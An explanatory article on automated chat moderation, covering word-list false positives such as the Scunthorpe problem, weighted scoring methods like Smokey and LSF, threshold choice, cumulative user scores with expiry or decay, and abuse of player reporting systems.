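Of these remedies, only human review of new entries can catch a mistake before it affects an innocent user. In February 2018, Google hastily changed its shopping search to remove weapons. The change also blocked searches for glue guns, the band Guns N' Roses and burgundy wine, because "burgundy" contains "gun". Testing the new rule on a day's searches would have revealed the problem. Reviewers can just as easily check new entries against place names, surnames and the service's own usernames. If AOL had checked its filter against a list of British towns, it would have discovered the problem with Scunthorpe before anyone there tried to register.

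Review takes time, though, and an operator facing a wave of abuse may want a new entry to work within minutes. An urgent entry can hold messages or record flags at first, and start blocking only after somebody has read the results. Few people on an English-speaking team would know the Turkish meaning of "am", so a list for several languages also needs reviewers who read each one.

### Three rules on the same twelve messages

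The invented example below uses a word list with three entries: "idiot", "ass" and "dick". The substring rule matches an entry anywhere in a message, even inside a longer word, while the whole-word rule matches it only as a separate word. The last column shows the whole-word rule with one exception, the phrase "Moby Dick". All three rules ignore capitalization and do not remove spaces. "Yes" means that the rule flags the message.

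| Message | Human judgement | Substring | Whole word | Whole word with exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| you are an idiot | abusive | yes | yes | yes |
| you play like ass | abusive | yes | yes | yes |
| shut up dickhead | abusive | yes | no | no |
| idiots, all of you | abusive | yes | no | no |
| ez, uninstall the game | abusive | no | no | no |
| nice assist | acceptable | yes | no | no |
| I need to change class | acceptable | yes | no | no |
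| reading Dickens for school | acceptable | yes | no | no |
| Moby Dick is the last boss | acceptable | yes | yes | no |
| he called me an idiot, can I report that? | acceptable | yes | yes | yes |
| lol I'm such an idiot | acceptable | yes | yes | yes |
| as soon as he respawns | acceptable | no | no | no |
| **False positives** | | **6** | **3** | **2** |
| **False negatives** | | **1** | **3** | **3** |

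The substring rule finds four of the five abusive messages, a recall of 80%, but it also flags six of the seven acceptable ones. If it removed spaces first, it would flag the seventh too, because "as soon" would become "assoon".

Whole-word matching halves the false positives, but it also halves the number of abusive messages found, from four to two. Precision stays at 40%, with two of five flagged messages abusive, compared with four of ten under the substring rule. The exception removes one more false positive, which raises precision to 50%.

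The operator can recover most of the lost recall by adding "dickhead" and "idiots" to the list. The whole-word rule with the exception then flags four abusive messages and still only two innocent ones, so precision rises to 67% and recall returns to 80%.

Better matching wouldn't correct the three messages that this improved filter gets wrong. The filter misses "Ez, uninstall the game" because it contains no listed word. It also blocks a report of abuse and a joke at the writer's own expense, and to let them through it would have to identify who is calling whom an idiot. These counts don't predict how the rules would do on real chat, where abuse is rarer and most acceptable messages contain nothing that resembles a listed word.

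### Why the same people keep getting blocked

A word filter makes the same decision every time it checks the same text. A tired moderator might reject Scunthorpe one day and accept it the next, but a filter with a faulty entry rejects it every time. The errors therefore repeatedly affect people who have a particular reason to type the blocked word, especially those whose own name it is.

The average error rate doesn't show how unevenly false positives can fall on players. In a game where 1,000 players each send 100 acceptable messages a day, a filter that wrongly flags 100 of those 100,000 messages has a false positive rate of 0.1%. If the errors were spread evenly, each player would get one false flag every ten days. If they all fell on ten players whose names or home towns match the word list, those ten would each get ten a day and everyone else would get none. If the service also added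 up flags on each account, those ten would soon look like its worst offenders.

Moving to another service may not help, because many operators start from the same free lists and make the same matching mistakes. Cockburn ran into the problem at Hotmail, at work and at the BBC. The name Scunthorpe caused trouble with AOL in 1996, with Google's SafeSearch filter in the early 2000s and with Facebook's advertising system in 2016. Language Log quotes an employee of Nipissing University in Canada who couldn't enter the university's web address on some sites.

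The people who choose a strict filter are often not the ones harmed by its mistakes. In 2004 SafeSearch was hiding the Sussex Archaeological Society because "Sussex" contains "sex". Smith recounts that Matt Cutts of Google defended the filter by saying that people who opted in to it were mostly happy for it to be cautious. That may well have been true of the people searching, but the archaeologists had not opted in. Similarly, in chat, a parent or a streamer can choose a strict setting and never notice which harmless messages it removes.

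People and organizations whose names are blocked then have to adapt. Hotmail told Cockburn to spell his name "C0ckburn", with a zero, but a filter that turns zeros back into letters would block that too. The Canadian magazine *The Beaver* became *Canada's History* in 2010, partly because filters kept blocking it. After Facebook took down the page of the French town of Bitche in 2021, officials in nearby Rohrbach-lès-Bitche shortened the name of their page as a precaution. When AOL changed the spelling of Scunthorpe, the computer scientist Rob Kling wrote in RISKS Digest that a company's willingness to "excise identities" for the sake of decency was itself a question of decency.

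Explaining an innocent word doesn't always help. In 2010 Microsoft suspended Josh Moore from its gaming service Xbox Live because his profile said he lived in Fort Gay, a real town in West Virginia. Moore explained this, but the company upheld the suspension and warned him that it might become permanent. It lifted the suspension several days later, after the town's mayor and the press had taken up the case. By then Moore had missed a *Call of Duty* tournament.

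Operators can look for these users without waiting for complaints. If one entry produces dozens of flags for an account that no other player has ever reported, a moderator should read a few of the messages. If the cause is a name, the service can exempt it for that person and for people writing to them. A moderator should approve the name first, because otherwise players will name their accounts after the insults they want to use.

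## Scoring a message with weights and rules

### Why a listed word is weak evidence

Even if a filter finds every listed word, the words alone don't show whether a message is abusive. In *Smokey*, Spertus (1997) collected messages sent through the feedback forms of three American political websites. Only 12% of the flames contained a vulgar word, and over a third of the messages with a vulgar word were not flames. A filter that flagged every vulgar message would have had a recall of 12% and a precision of less than two-thirds.

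*Hidden behind the obvious* allows the same comparison on a larger set of tweets, with lists of 1,532 slurs and 298 swear words. Only 764 of the 2,927 abusive tweets (26%) contained a listed word. Of all tweets with a listed word, 37% were abusive, 34% were offensive but not abusive, and 28% were harmless.

Swearing seems to be a better clue in Twitch chat. Fuchs and colleagues' language model labelled 63% of toxic messages there as containing profanity, usually together with harassment. Twitch defines swearing itself as toxic, which raises that figure somewhat, but profanity was the main problem in only 10% of the toxic messages.

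The same words can also be hostile to one reader and friendly to another. One visitor wrote "Newt Gingrich is an a------" to NewtWatch, a site that criticised the Republican politician. Spertus points out that the message would have been a flame if sent to The Right Side of the Web, a conservative site.

### Smokey's 47 features

Spertus's program, Smokey, first ran each sentence through a parser, which works out grammatical structure. It then applied its rules to produce 47 features. A feature was 1 if its rule applied to the sentence and 0 if it didn't, except for one that counted exclamation marks. Smokey added up each feature across all the sentences, giving 47 numbers for each message.

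The rules fell into classes such as commands, insults, profanity, condescension, politeness and praise. The table shows how often some of them applied in Spertus's 1,222 messages and how many of the matching sentences came from flames. For comparison, about 7% of all the messages were flames.

| Rule | Example | Matching sentences | Share from flames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative word near "you" | "You Sick idiotic liberals!" | 19 | 74% |
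| Obscene word, no "villain" named | "What the f--- is your problem?" | 17 | 59% |
| "You" plus a noun other than "guys" or "folks" | "you flamers" | 30 | 53% |
| Short insulting phrase | "get a life" | 33 | 39% |
| "You guys" | "I'll be giving you guys a call soon." | 38 | 21% |
| Negative word with no target that Smokey recognised | "the most pathetic thing I believe I have ever seen" | 128 | 20% |
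| Command with "keep up" or "keep … work" | "Keep up the good work." | 112 | 1% |

A negative word was far more likely to come from a flame when it was near the word "you" (74% versus 20%), although some of the counts are small.

Spertus made a separate list of "villains" for each site, made up of people whom the site's readers disliked. She also listed web browsers, because visitors swore at them when pages wouldn't load properly. All four sentences that combined an obscene word with a villain came from acceptable messages.

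The parser misread "Cool page" as an order to cool a page, and "Just saw our link" as an order to cut a link with a saw. Smokey also missed "G E T O V E R I T" because of the spaces, and often mistook sarcasm for praise.

Smokey classified messages with a decision tree, a series of questions about a message's features, rather than by adding up points. Spertus used the program C4.5 to learn the tree from 720 labelled messages. One of the resulting rules classified a message as a flame if it contained both a negative word with no recognised target and a phrase such as "get a life".

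Such programs learn poorly when one class is much larger than the other, so Spertus first removed messages that matched any of ten friendly rules, including the one for "keep up the good work". Smokey treated all of these messages as acceptable. The rules removed 397 of the 720 training messages, including 10 of the 58 flames, which the tree therefore could not catch.

### How well Smokey did

Four Microsoft employees, two men and two women, rated each message as "flame", "maybe" or "okay". Each rater saw messages from only one site because they had to keep the recipient's politics in mind. All four agreed on 80% of the messages. Spertus counted a message as a flame if at least three raters called it one, and as acceptable if at least three chose "okay" and nobody chose "flame".

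She then tested Smokey on 502 new messages and left out those on which the raters had disagreed. The table shows the remaining 460.

| Smokey's verdict | Flames | Acceptable messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flame | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Maybe | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Okay | 10 | 422 | 432 |
| Total | 28 | 432 | 460 |

Spertus treated "maybe" as a flag. Smokey then classified 18 of the 28 flames (64%) and 422 of the 432 acceptable messages (98%) correctly. Its precision was also 64%, because 18 of the 28 messages it flagged were flames. Its recall was a large improvement on 12%, but with only 28 flames, each one changes the recall by almost four percentage points. Leaving out the disputed messages also made the test easier.

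Precision would be lower on a service with less abuse. At the 2.4% base rate that Fuchs and colleagues found on Twitch, 240 of 10,000 messages would be abusive. With the same error rates, Smokey would flag about 154 of them and about 226 acceptable messages, a precision of about 41%. Spertus proposed a use that could tolerate such errors, in which the owner of a controversial website could read suspected flames after the other mail.

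### Weights that depend on the target

Smokey's rules show that it matters whom an insult is about. In 2012, Chen, Zhu and colleagues built this into a numerical score in *Detecting Offensive Language in Social Media to Protect Adolescent Online Safety*. Their Lexical Syntactic Feature method (LSF) uses a list of 359 strong words, each with a weight of 1, and a list of 251 weak words, each with a weight of 0.5. All swear words count as strong. Other insults and obscene terms count as strong if more than 80% of their uses in the team's data were offensive. The rest, such as "stupid" and "liar", count as weak.

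A parser then identifies grammatical links between the words. If a listed word has a link to "you", a user's name or another term for a person, LSF multiplies its weight by 2. For a link to another offensive word, it multiplies by 1.5. Chen and colleagues call this multiplier an intensifier. The score of a sentence is the sum over its listed words:

sentence score = sum of (word weight × intensifier)

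LSF flags a sentence that scores 1 or more. The paper doesn't give the intensifier for words with neither kind of link, but it must be 1 if a strong word alone is to reach the threshold, as the team intended.

| Sentence | Calculation | Score | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| This game is stupid | 0.5 × 1 | 0.5 | no |
| You stupid | 0.5 × 2 | 1 | yes |
| This video is fake and stupid | (0.5 × 1.5) + (0.5 × 1.5) | 1.5 | yes |

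The same word is harmless in the first sentence and an insult in the second. The third is based on a false positive that Chen and colleagues report, in which "fake and stupid" described a video clip. Both words are weak, but their combined score exceeds the threshold even though neither describes a person.

Using grammar instead of distance lets LSF connect words that are far apart. In "You, by any means, an idiot", the parser links "idiot" to "you". But the parser needs reasonably well-formed sentences, and typing errors were the main reason LSF missed offensive ones. Parsing also makes LSF slower than a word search, at about 10 milliseconds per sentence. To save time, it parses only sentences that contain a listed word.

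### Why LSF's results varied so much

The team tested LSF on 1,700 sentences from YouTube comments, 173 of which people had marked as offensive. Its precision was 98.24% and its recall 94.34%. The team also tried five simpler methods, none of which had a recall above 70%. One flagged a sentence if it contained both an offensive word and a term for a person. Three others also required the two to appear within two, three and five consecutive words, respectively. The fifth required a grammatical link between them but didn't distinguish strong offensive words from weak ones.

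The comparison favours LSF because Chen and colleagues defined an offensive sentence in almost the same way as LSF's own rule. They counted a sentence as offensive if it contained a strong word, or a weak word that described another user. The test therefore mainly shows that LSF can apply their definition. The simpler methods were bound to do worse because they all required a mention of a person, which the definition doesn't require for strong words.

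In *Detecting Cyberbullying in Online Communities*, Bretschneider and Peters (2016) rebuilt LSF from its published description and tested it on posts from two game forums. They counted a post as harassment only if it attacked a person. In the World of Warcraft forum, the program flagged about 708 of 16,975 posts, but only 76 of those were harassment, a precision of 10.73%. The 16,975 posts contained 137 cases of harassment, so recall was 55.47%. In the League of Legends forum, precision was 13.56% and recall 64.53%.

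Bretschneider and Peters attribute the drop to their narrower definition and to longer posts that mention many things besides people, such as companies and game characters. LSF flags any strong word, even in a complaint about the game. Their own program, which looked for fixed patterns linking an insult to a person, had 59% precision in the first forum and 74% in the second, with recall only slightly below LSF's. For a service that wants to stop personal attacks but allow swearing, requiring a target seems well worth the few cases it misses.

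*thaulab@EEUCA 2026* (Guragain, Estecha Garitagoitia and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler version of the idea for World of Tanks chat, which checks the word before the abusive one instead of parsing the sentence. The system classifies the message as an insult if that word is "you", as harmless if it is "I", and as offensive but not an insult to a player if it is a game term such as "arty" (artillery). This rule would let through "lol I'm such an idiot", which a plain word search flags. However, the team uses it only for the roughly 6% of messages on which two trained neural models disagree, and warns that applying it to every message could cause false positives. The rule also misses targets that the sender doesn't name, which is common in languages that often leave out pronouns.

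### Judging users from their sentences

Chen and colleagues also used LSF to identify offensive users. LSF takes each user's average score per post, because adding up sentence scores would make talkative users look worse than quiet ones.

Adding up sentence scores can also miss an insult that spans more than one sentence, such as the paper's example, "Stupid guys need more care. You are one of them." LSF therefore scores every post twice, once sentence by sentence and once with commas replacing the full stops so that the parser treats the post as one sentence. It keeps the higher score because joining the sentences sometimes changes their meaning.

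A trained classifier then combines the average with other features of the user's writing. These include short sentences, capital letters, commands and words about subjects that bullies often pick on, such as religion or disability. The team also wanted to separate habitually offensive users from people who had sworn during one argument. They thought a user should not count as offensive if all of the user's offensive words fell on five of the 100 days they had posted.

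Three volunteers rated each user, and the team kept only those on whom all three agreed. Among 162 users whose posts contained no strong words, LSF with the writing features had 77.9% precision and 77.8% recall. In another group of 198, whose posts could include strong words, a classifier that used the offensive words themselves did better than one that used LSF scores, so the LSF score was useful only when the abuse was subtle.

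Half the users in each group were offensive, a far higher share than normal. If one user in 20 were offensive and the error rates stayed the same, precision would fall from 78% to about 16%. That might be good enough for choosing accounts for a moderator to review, but not for automatic bans. An average also doesn't account for when each post was written, whereas old points in a running total can be set to expire.

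### Adding up points in current products

Some commercial filters use weighted scores without analyzing grammar. QuickBlox's *Chat Moderation* describes a system in which an app's developer gives each rule a score from 0 to 1,000. A rule can be a pattern or a file of words, and each match adds the rule's score to the message's total. A message that contains a 2-point word three times scores 6, and a message with one 3-point word and one 2-point word scores 5.

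The developer also sets the total at which the system blocks a message. If that total is 6, the system blocks the first message and delivers the second, with both words masked if the developer has set a mask. A score lets the system respond differently to one mild word and to several, which a simple list can't do. But the score doesn't depend on the target, so a player who swears three times about a slow server gets the same score as one who swears three times at a teammate.

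Mako Networks' *Custom Phrases* describes a web page filter that can count a repeated phrase either once per page or every time it appears. In chat, counting every use helps against someone who fills the screen with a slur, but it also penalises a player who repeats "damn" for emphasis. Long messages tend to score higher because they have more room for listed words, though this matters less in a game than in a forum.

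A system can also have several thresholds, each with its own action. Forcepoint's *Phrase score and lexical rule thresholds* describes an e-mail filter that applies the action for the highest threshold a message passes. A chat service could similarly mask words at 3 points, hold the message for a moderator at 6 and block it at 10.

### Choosing the weights

Most operators would probably begin by guessing the weights, and can then use labelled messages to find which guesses are wrong. In *Offensive Language Detection Using Multi-level Classification* (2010), Razavi, Inkpen and colleagues assigned weights from 1 to 5 by hand to about 2,700 words and phrases, then adjusted them in several rounds on labelled messages. When they extended a trained classifier with a final stage that used these weights, it classified 118 of 122 test messages correctly, up from 111.

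That final stage used the number of matches at each weight and the highest and average weights in the message, rather than a simple total. The highest weight is useful because a total can rank five mild swear words above a single vicious slur.

Weights can also come directly from counting. If 42 of the 50 labelled messages that contain a word are abusive, the word's share is 84%. Guragain and colleagues treat a word as a reliable sign of a serious type of abuse, such as threats, only if at least 80% of the messages that contain it are of that type. The word must also appear in at least five messages, which is still very few, since a word would pass with four messages of that type out of five.

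The share of a word's uses that are abusive shows how reliably the word signals abuse, but not how much harm it does. "Noob" and "kys" (short for "kill yourself") might both be abusive nine times out of ten, but "kys" deserves far more points. The most serious abuse also has the fewest examples. Guragain and colleagues had 42,959 training messages, including only 60 threats and 24 extremist messages. People have to set the severity weights for words used in such rare kinds of abuse by judgement.

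Labelling messages out of context can make the weights too high. *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (2021) had people label the same tweets with and without the preceding conversation. They marked 18% as abusive without it and 10% with it, and tweets with swear words were especially likely to look abusive in isolation. If an operator has single chat lines labelled without the surrounding conversation, the resulting weights for swear words will probably cause a lot of friendly swearing to be flagged.

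The operator also needs to test the weights on messages that played no part in setting them. Spertus tried a weighted sum as well, using linear regression, which finds the weights that best fit the labels. It did very well on messages held back from her first 720, but on the later test set it recognised 97% of the acceptable messages and only 39% of the flames. She thought this was because she had adjusted the features to fit all of the first 720 messages, including those held back, for example by adding any insulting adjective that the program had missed.

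### Choosing the threshold

To choose a threshold, the operator scores a set of labelled messages and counts the errors at each possible threshold. The set should be a random sample of real chat, because a sample found by searching for swear words contains too much abuse and makes the filter's precision look better than it is. The invented example below has 1,000 messages, of which 50 are abusive.

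| Flag at or above | Abusive messages flagged | False positives | False negatives | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 10 | 40% | 80% |
| 2 | 32 | 16 | 18 | 67% | 64% |
| 3 | 24 | 6 | 26 | 80% | 48% |
| 5 | 12 | 1 | 38 | 92% | 24% |

Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Smokey's results show the same trade-off on real messages. If Spertus had counted only the "flame" verdicts and not the "maybe" ones, precision would have risen from 64% to 71% (10 of 14), but recall would have fallen from 64% to 36% (10 of 28).

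The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. If the two are equally bad, a threshold of 3 is best in the example because it gives the fewest errors, 32. In a children's game, a missed insult might count as three times as bad as a wrongly blocked message. The weighted total is then lowest at a threshold of 2, where it is 16 + (3 × 18) = 70, compared with 84 at a threshold of 3. If a wrongly blocked message is three times as bad as a missed insult, a threshold of 5 is best, with a weighted total of (3 × 1) + 38 = 41.

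The right threshold also depends on what action a flag triggers. A threshold of 2 might be fine for masking words but harsh if every flag led to a mute. Some companies start with a very high threshold. LiveLike's *AI content Moderation* describes a chat product that hides messages using a toxicity classifier with a default threshold of 0.99, on a scale that runs up to 1.

Ten abusive messages in the example score 0 because they match no rule, so no threshold above zero can catch them. Catching them requires new words or rules, which bring new false positives. Bretschneider and Peters cite earlier research in which long word lists raised recall and lowered precision, while short lists of severe words did the opposite. After any large change to the list, the operator should count the errors again, because the old threshold may no longer be the best.

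## Adding up a user's score over time

### Why services keep a record

A single flag is weak evidence that a user is abusive. At the rate of abuse found on Twitch, fewer than half of Smokey's flags would be right, so muting every flagged sender would punish more innocent people than abusive ones. Ten flags on one account in an evening are much stronger evidence, because a filter is unlikely to make ten separate mistakes about the same person.

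A user's record shows whether they lose their temper once a year or every night. Many services therefore keep a cumulative user score, which adds up points from the user's flagged messages, and act when the score reaches a threshold.

Company figures suggest that a small group of users causes much of the trouble. Xbox (2023), Microsoft's games service, reported that it temporarily suspended fewer than 1% of players in 2022 and suspended a third of those again. In Rocket League's *Language Ban System* (2018), the developer, Psyonix, counted about 520,000 bans on 283,000 accounts in a year, with 34% of the accounts banned more than once. These repeatedly banned accounts must have received about 64% of the bans, roughly three and a half each. But the figures don't show how many of these people were habitually abusive and how many kept typing a word that the system misjudged.

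### A separate count for each word

Psyonix introduced its automatic Language Ban in August 2017. According to Rocket League's *New Ban Practices and Season 4 Rewards Update* (2017), the system searched players' reports for a secret list of over 20 words, such as racial slurs, and their variants. Each word had its own threshold, and reaching any one of them led to a ban. Bans typically lasted 24 hours at first, then 72 hours, then a week, and finally became permanent.

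In this design, each word's threshold serves as its severity weight. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Rocket League now auto-bans players using abusive words* explains that players might get away with using some words once or twice, but not others. Separate counts also keep mistaken flags for different words from adding up. If three words each have a threshold of 3, a player wrongly flagged once for each word would be banned only after two more flags for any one of them.

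Separate thresholds for each word let a player avoid a ban by spreading abuse across the list. If there were 20 words with a threshold of 3 each, someone could use every word twice, 40 insults in all, without being banned. Psyonix didn't announce whether the counts expire. If they don't, even a player who swears twice a year will eventually reach a threshold.

Rocket League's *Tournaments Update* (March 2018) announced that a chat ban would become the first penalty for abusive language. When somebody reported a player, the system would now scan the match's full chat log. If it found language that broke the rules, it would ban the player from chatting in online matches for 24 hours, and for up to a month after further offences. Players who continued after a month-long chat ban could be banned from the game.

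Scanning the whole log lets the system find abuse that the reporter didn't mention. But after a single report, the filter can also wrongly flag anything the player typed in that match.

### Points in one total

A single total is simpler, and it catches people who vary their insults. pm2plugins' *Infractions* describes a game-server plugin that works this way. By default, a match in the swear filter adds 1 point and a match in a separate AI filter adds 2. Points expire after seven days. The plugin mutes a player for 30 minutes at 5 points, removes them from the server at 10, and bans them for a week at 15. The server's owner can change all of these numbers.

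Under the plugin's rules, five mild swear words in a week are grounds for a mute, and a group of friends could easily reach that in one evening. If both filters can score the same message, a harmless sentence that both wrongly flag adds 3 points, and two such sentences are enough for a mute. The server's staff can see the points but players can't, so a player with 4 points doesn't know to be careful.

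The operator also has to decide how much of a person's activity the total should cover. A company that runs several games could keep one score for each player across all of them, or a separate score for each game. A single score makes it harder to avoid a penalty by moving between games, but it carries a mistake made in one game into all the others.

### Strikes

A strike is a point that a service adds only after it has decided that the user broke a rule. On Xbox, each penalty comes with one or more strikes, which stay on the player's record for six months. Profanity brings one strike and sexually inappropriate behaviour two, according to TechRaptor's *Xbox introduced strike based enforcement system against hate speech cheating more*. The length of the suspension depends on the player's total:

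| Strikes on record | Suspension |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 1 day |
| 3 | 3 days |
| 4 | 7 days |
| 5 | 14 days |
| 6 | 21 days |
| 7 | 60 days |
| 8 | 365 days |

The suspensions cover social features such as messaging, party chat and multiplayer games. A player who earned one strike a month would level off at about six strikes, because the oldest would expire as each new one arrived. Every new strike would then bring another three-week suspension, but the player would never reach the year-long suspension.

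The totals on Xbox should contain fewer errors than the plugin's, because a player gets a strike only after a member of the safety team has reviewed a report and found it accurate. If the company reverses a penalty on appeal, it also removes the strike. Reviewing reports takes staff time. ADL's *Disruption and Harms in Online Gaming Resource*, a guide for game studios from an American anti-hate organisation, warns that fully manual review is probably unworkable for more than several thousand players. Waiting for reports reduces the work, since staff don't have to read everything players write.

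### Warnings from other users

AOL Instant Messenger (AIM), a chat program from the 1990s, left the scoring to its users. Anyone who received an annoying or offensive message could warn the sender, and each warning raised the sender's warning level, a percentage. According to AOL's help file, a warning slowed down the sender's messages. AOL wrote in the registration agreement that it did not read messages and was not responsible for warnings, which users could issue "in their sole discretion".

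AIM's warnings needed no word list, so users could give them for sarcasm, a veiled threat or an insult in any language. They also avoided the false positives that word lists produce when a harmless word, such as Scunthorpe, contains an obscene one. But a warning showed only that the recipient was annoyed, possibly by a message that broke no rule.

*Regulating users of online forums* (Morris, Bosco and colleagues, 2002), a patent that AOL filed in 1998, explains the reasoning behind such a system in detail. It calls the score an "evil index", which starts at 100 in the patent's example and falls with each offence. The first offence takes off 5 units, the second 10, and each later one 15, because "everyone makes a few mistakes". The index then recovers by 2 units an hour in chat rooms, where most flaming happened, and by 5 an hour elsewhere. Three offences in quick succession would lower it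 to 70, and a full recovery would take 15 hours in a chat room or 6 elsewhere. Users could speed up the recovery by clicking on advertisements.

The patent lists many options, and AIM may not have used all of them. Several were meant to limit spiteful warnings. Users could warn someone only after that person had sent them a message or otherwise affected them, and they could not answer a warning with another warning. Anonymous warnings counted for less. A companion patent, *Self-policing, rate limiting online forums*, also proposed limiting how many warnings a user could give in a day or a week.

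### Letting old points fade

Most of these systems remove old points, because old messages are a poor guide to how someone behaves now. Usually, each point counts in full until a set date and then expires. This makes the result depend heavily on timing. Suppose a player gets a 3-point flag, points expire after seven days, and the mute threshold is 5. If a second 3-point flag comes an hour before the first expires, the total is 6 and the system mutes the player. If it comes an hour after, the total is only 3, so the system doesn't mute them.

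Gradual fading avoids the sudden drop. Each time the system flags a message, it first reduces the old score according to how much time has passed, and then adds the new points:

new score = old score × 2^(−t/h) + w

Here t is the time since the last update, w is the number of new points, and h is the half-life, the time a score takes to fall by half if no points are added. With a half-life of seven days, a score of 4 falls to 2 after one week and to 1 after two. The system has to store only the latest score and its date, whereas expiry requires storing a date for every flag.

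The table follows a player who gets flags worth 3, 3 and 1 points on days 0, 7 and 14.

| Day | New points | Score with a 7-day half-life | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | (3 × 0.5) + 3 = 4.5 | 6 |
| 14 | 1 | (4.5 × 0.5) + 1 = 3.25 | 7 |

With a threshold of 5, the plain sum leads to a mute on day 7, but the faded score peaks at 4.5 and never leads to one. With fading, two 3-point flags would lead to a mute only if they came within about four days of each other.

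Players who keep misbehaving can still cross the threshold even though their scores fade. A player with a 3-point flag every week would have scores of 3, 4.5 and then 5.25, crossing the threshold in the third week. But a player with a 1-point flag every week would never get above 2. That seems right if the flags are for mild swear words, but not if they are for insulting the same person every Friday. Morris and colleagues suggested adding "permanent evil", a part of the score that doesn't fade, for people who misbehave consistently.

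Measuring the half-life in days also favours people who play rarely. Someone who plays only on Saturdays loses half their score between sessions without having behaved well in a single match. A service could instead measure the half-life in matches, so that a score falls only when the user plays and doesn't fade during a ban.

### How small errors accumulate

A score that adds up a user's flags also adds up the filter's mistakes. If a player sends 200 acceptable messages a day and the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable messages, the player will get an average of one false flag every five days, or 1.4 in 7 days and 6 in 30 days.

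These are averages, and some players will be unluckier than others. If the mistakes are independent of one another, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of each possible number. When the average is m, the chance of exactly k false flags is

e^(−m) × m^k / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (0! is 1). Adding up the results for 0 to 4 flags and subtracting the sum from 1 gives the chance of 5 or more. For an average of 1.4, it is about 1.4%. For an average of 6, it is about 72%. If each flag is worth 1 point and the threshold is 5, keeping points for 30 days instead of 7 turns a rare mistake into the normal result for a player who has done nothing wrong.

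In a game with 100,000 such players, 1.4% means that about 1,400 would be at or above the threshold at any given time. Because the risk recurs each week, about 53% of all 100,000 players would have at least one week with five or more false flags over 52 weeks.

Each flag from the plugin's AI filter is worth 2 points, so three are enough for a mute. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of messages, the same calculation gives the player a 17% chance of reaching the threshold within seven days.

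Fading can be less forgiving than expiry. With a half-life of seven days, the same player's score would average about 2.0, compared with 1.4 under a seven-day expiry, because old points never disappear completely. A half-life of just under five days would give the same average as the seven-day expiry.

A plain total also penalizes talkative people more. With the same filter accuracy, a player who sends 20 messages a day instead of 200 has less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting five false flags in a week.

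### When the errors come together

In practice, false flags are rarely independent, because a filter that wrongly flags a word will flag it again when the word is repeated. A team fighting a boss called Moby Dick will type the name many times in one match. Suppose that the player's false flags still average 1.4 a week but always arrive in bursts of five. A burst then occurs about once every three and a half weeks, and one is enough to reach the threshold. The chance of reaching it in a given week rises from 1.4% to 24%.

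Ten flags against a user are strong evidence only if they are ten separate judgements. If they all come from one bad entry in the word list, they are hardly better evidence than one flag, which undermines the argument for keeping a record.

The table compares possible remedies for the player who sends 200 acceptable messages a day, now spread over four matches. The percentages are the chance that the player has reached the threshold of 5 flags at a given time. In the middle column, the false flags are independent and spread evenly over 20 listed words. In the last column, the same average number arrives in bursts of five, each within one match and on one word. The last row assumes that other players report this player in one match out of 20, for reasons unrelated to the filter's mistakes.

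| Rule | Scattered errors | Bursts of five |
|---|---|---|
| Count every flag for 30 days | 72% | 70% |
| Count every flag for 7 days | 1.4% | 24% |
| Separate 30-day count for each word | 0.03% | 70% |
| At most one flag per match, for 30 days | 70% | 0.8% |
| As in the first row, but at least 1% of messages must also have a flag | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Count only flags in reported matches, for 30 days | under 0.01% | 6% |

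Keeping a separate count for each word, as Rocket League did, protects users well against scattered errors but not against repeated ones. Counting each match as a single incident has the opposite effect. An operator who combined remedies, by counting one flag per match and letting flags expire after seven days, would keep the chance of wrongly penalizing a user below 1.5% for either kind of error.

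Each remedy also lets some abuse through. With a seven-day expiry, a player can send four abusive messages every week indefinitely. If each match counts only once, a player who types thirty slurs in one match gets the same score as one who types a single slur. The service can reduce this problem by using the highest severity weight in the match and by acting at once on the worst messages, regardless of the sender's total.

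A rate per message does best in the table, and Chen and colleagues averaged users' scores for much the same reason, but players can easily manipulate a rate. A player can lower theirs by typing "gg" fifty times. Someone who sends 1,400 messages a week could include 13 insults and stay below 1% without even trying. The rate is also unreliable for newcomers, because one false flag in a player's first ten messages puts it at 10%. This is why the rule in the table also requires five flags.

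Requiring a report brings in a second opinion from someone who was there, but it misses abuse that nobody reports. According to the ADL guide, typically only 5–10% of active players submit reports.

None of these rules would protect a player whose surname is on the word list, so the operator still has to correct the list or exempt the name.

### Reports and warnings as weapons

Yin, Shen and Xiao (2026), in *I Don't Have Faith in the Developers to Use My Feedback*, surveyed 98 players and interviewed 19. They found that players reported others both to improve the community in the long run and to get revenge in the short run. A report made in anger may still be accurate, but a system that adds a point to a user's score for each report lets angry players punish whoever they blame for a defeat.

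League of Legends provides some evidence on how often reports are wrong. For some years the game had a Tribunal, in which other players judged people who had been reported. *Exploring Cyberbullying and Other Toxic Behavior in Team Competition Online Games* (2015) found that the reviewers pardoned 26% of them. Some of the pardoned players may have behaved badly by the standards of those in the match, so not all of these reports were necessarily dishonest. But a system that punished people on reports alone would have punished all the pardoned players. The study also found a median of one report per match, even though at least four other players would have seen the behaviour.

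Because most matches produce so few reports, a small organised group can easily make a player look exceptionally bad. In New World, an online game from Amazon, groups of players called companies fight scheduled wars over territory. PC Gamer's *Are New World players getting each other banned to win wars?* describes players' complaints that rival companies had reported their best fighters shortly before a war so that 24-hour bans would keep them out of it. According to the article, some of Amazon's forum moderators indicated that enough reports led to an automatic ban, while other moderators and an Amazon spokesperson insisted that a person reviewed each report.

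Sportskeeda's *Players point out major flaw in Minecraft reporting system* describes a similar accusation from Minecraft players, that mass reports alone got popular streamers banned for seven days. The claims are unconfirmed, and they conflict with Mojang's statement that an investigator reviews each report. Streamers are still obvious targets, since they have large audiences and a ban can cost them a week's income.

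AIM had the same problem decades earlier. A post on the security mailing list Bugtraq, *various *lame* DoS attacks* (1998), reported that AIM limited how far one user could raise another's warning level, but that the limit reset with each new session. One persistent user could therefore raise someone's level to 100%, and AOL would then disconnect that person if they wrote at a normal pace. The attacker first had to get the target to send some messages, but *AOL Instant Messanger* (Camacho, 2003) described programs that worked without this step.

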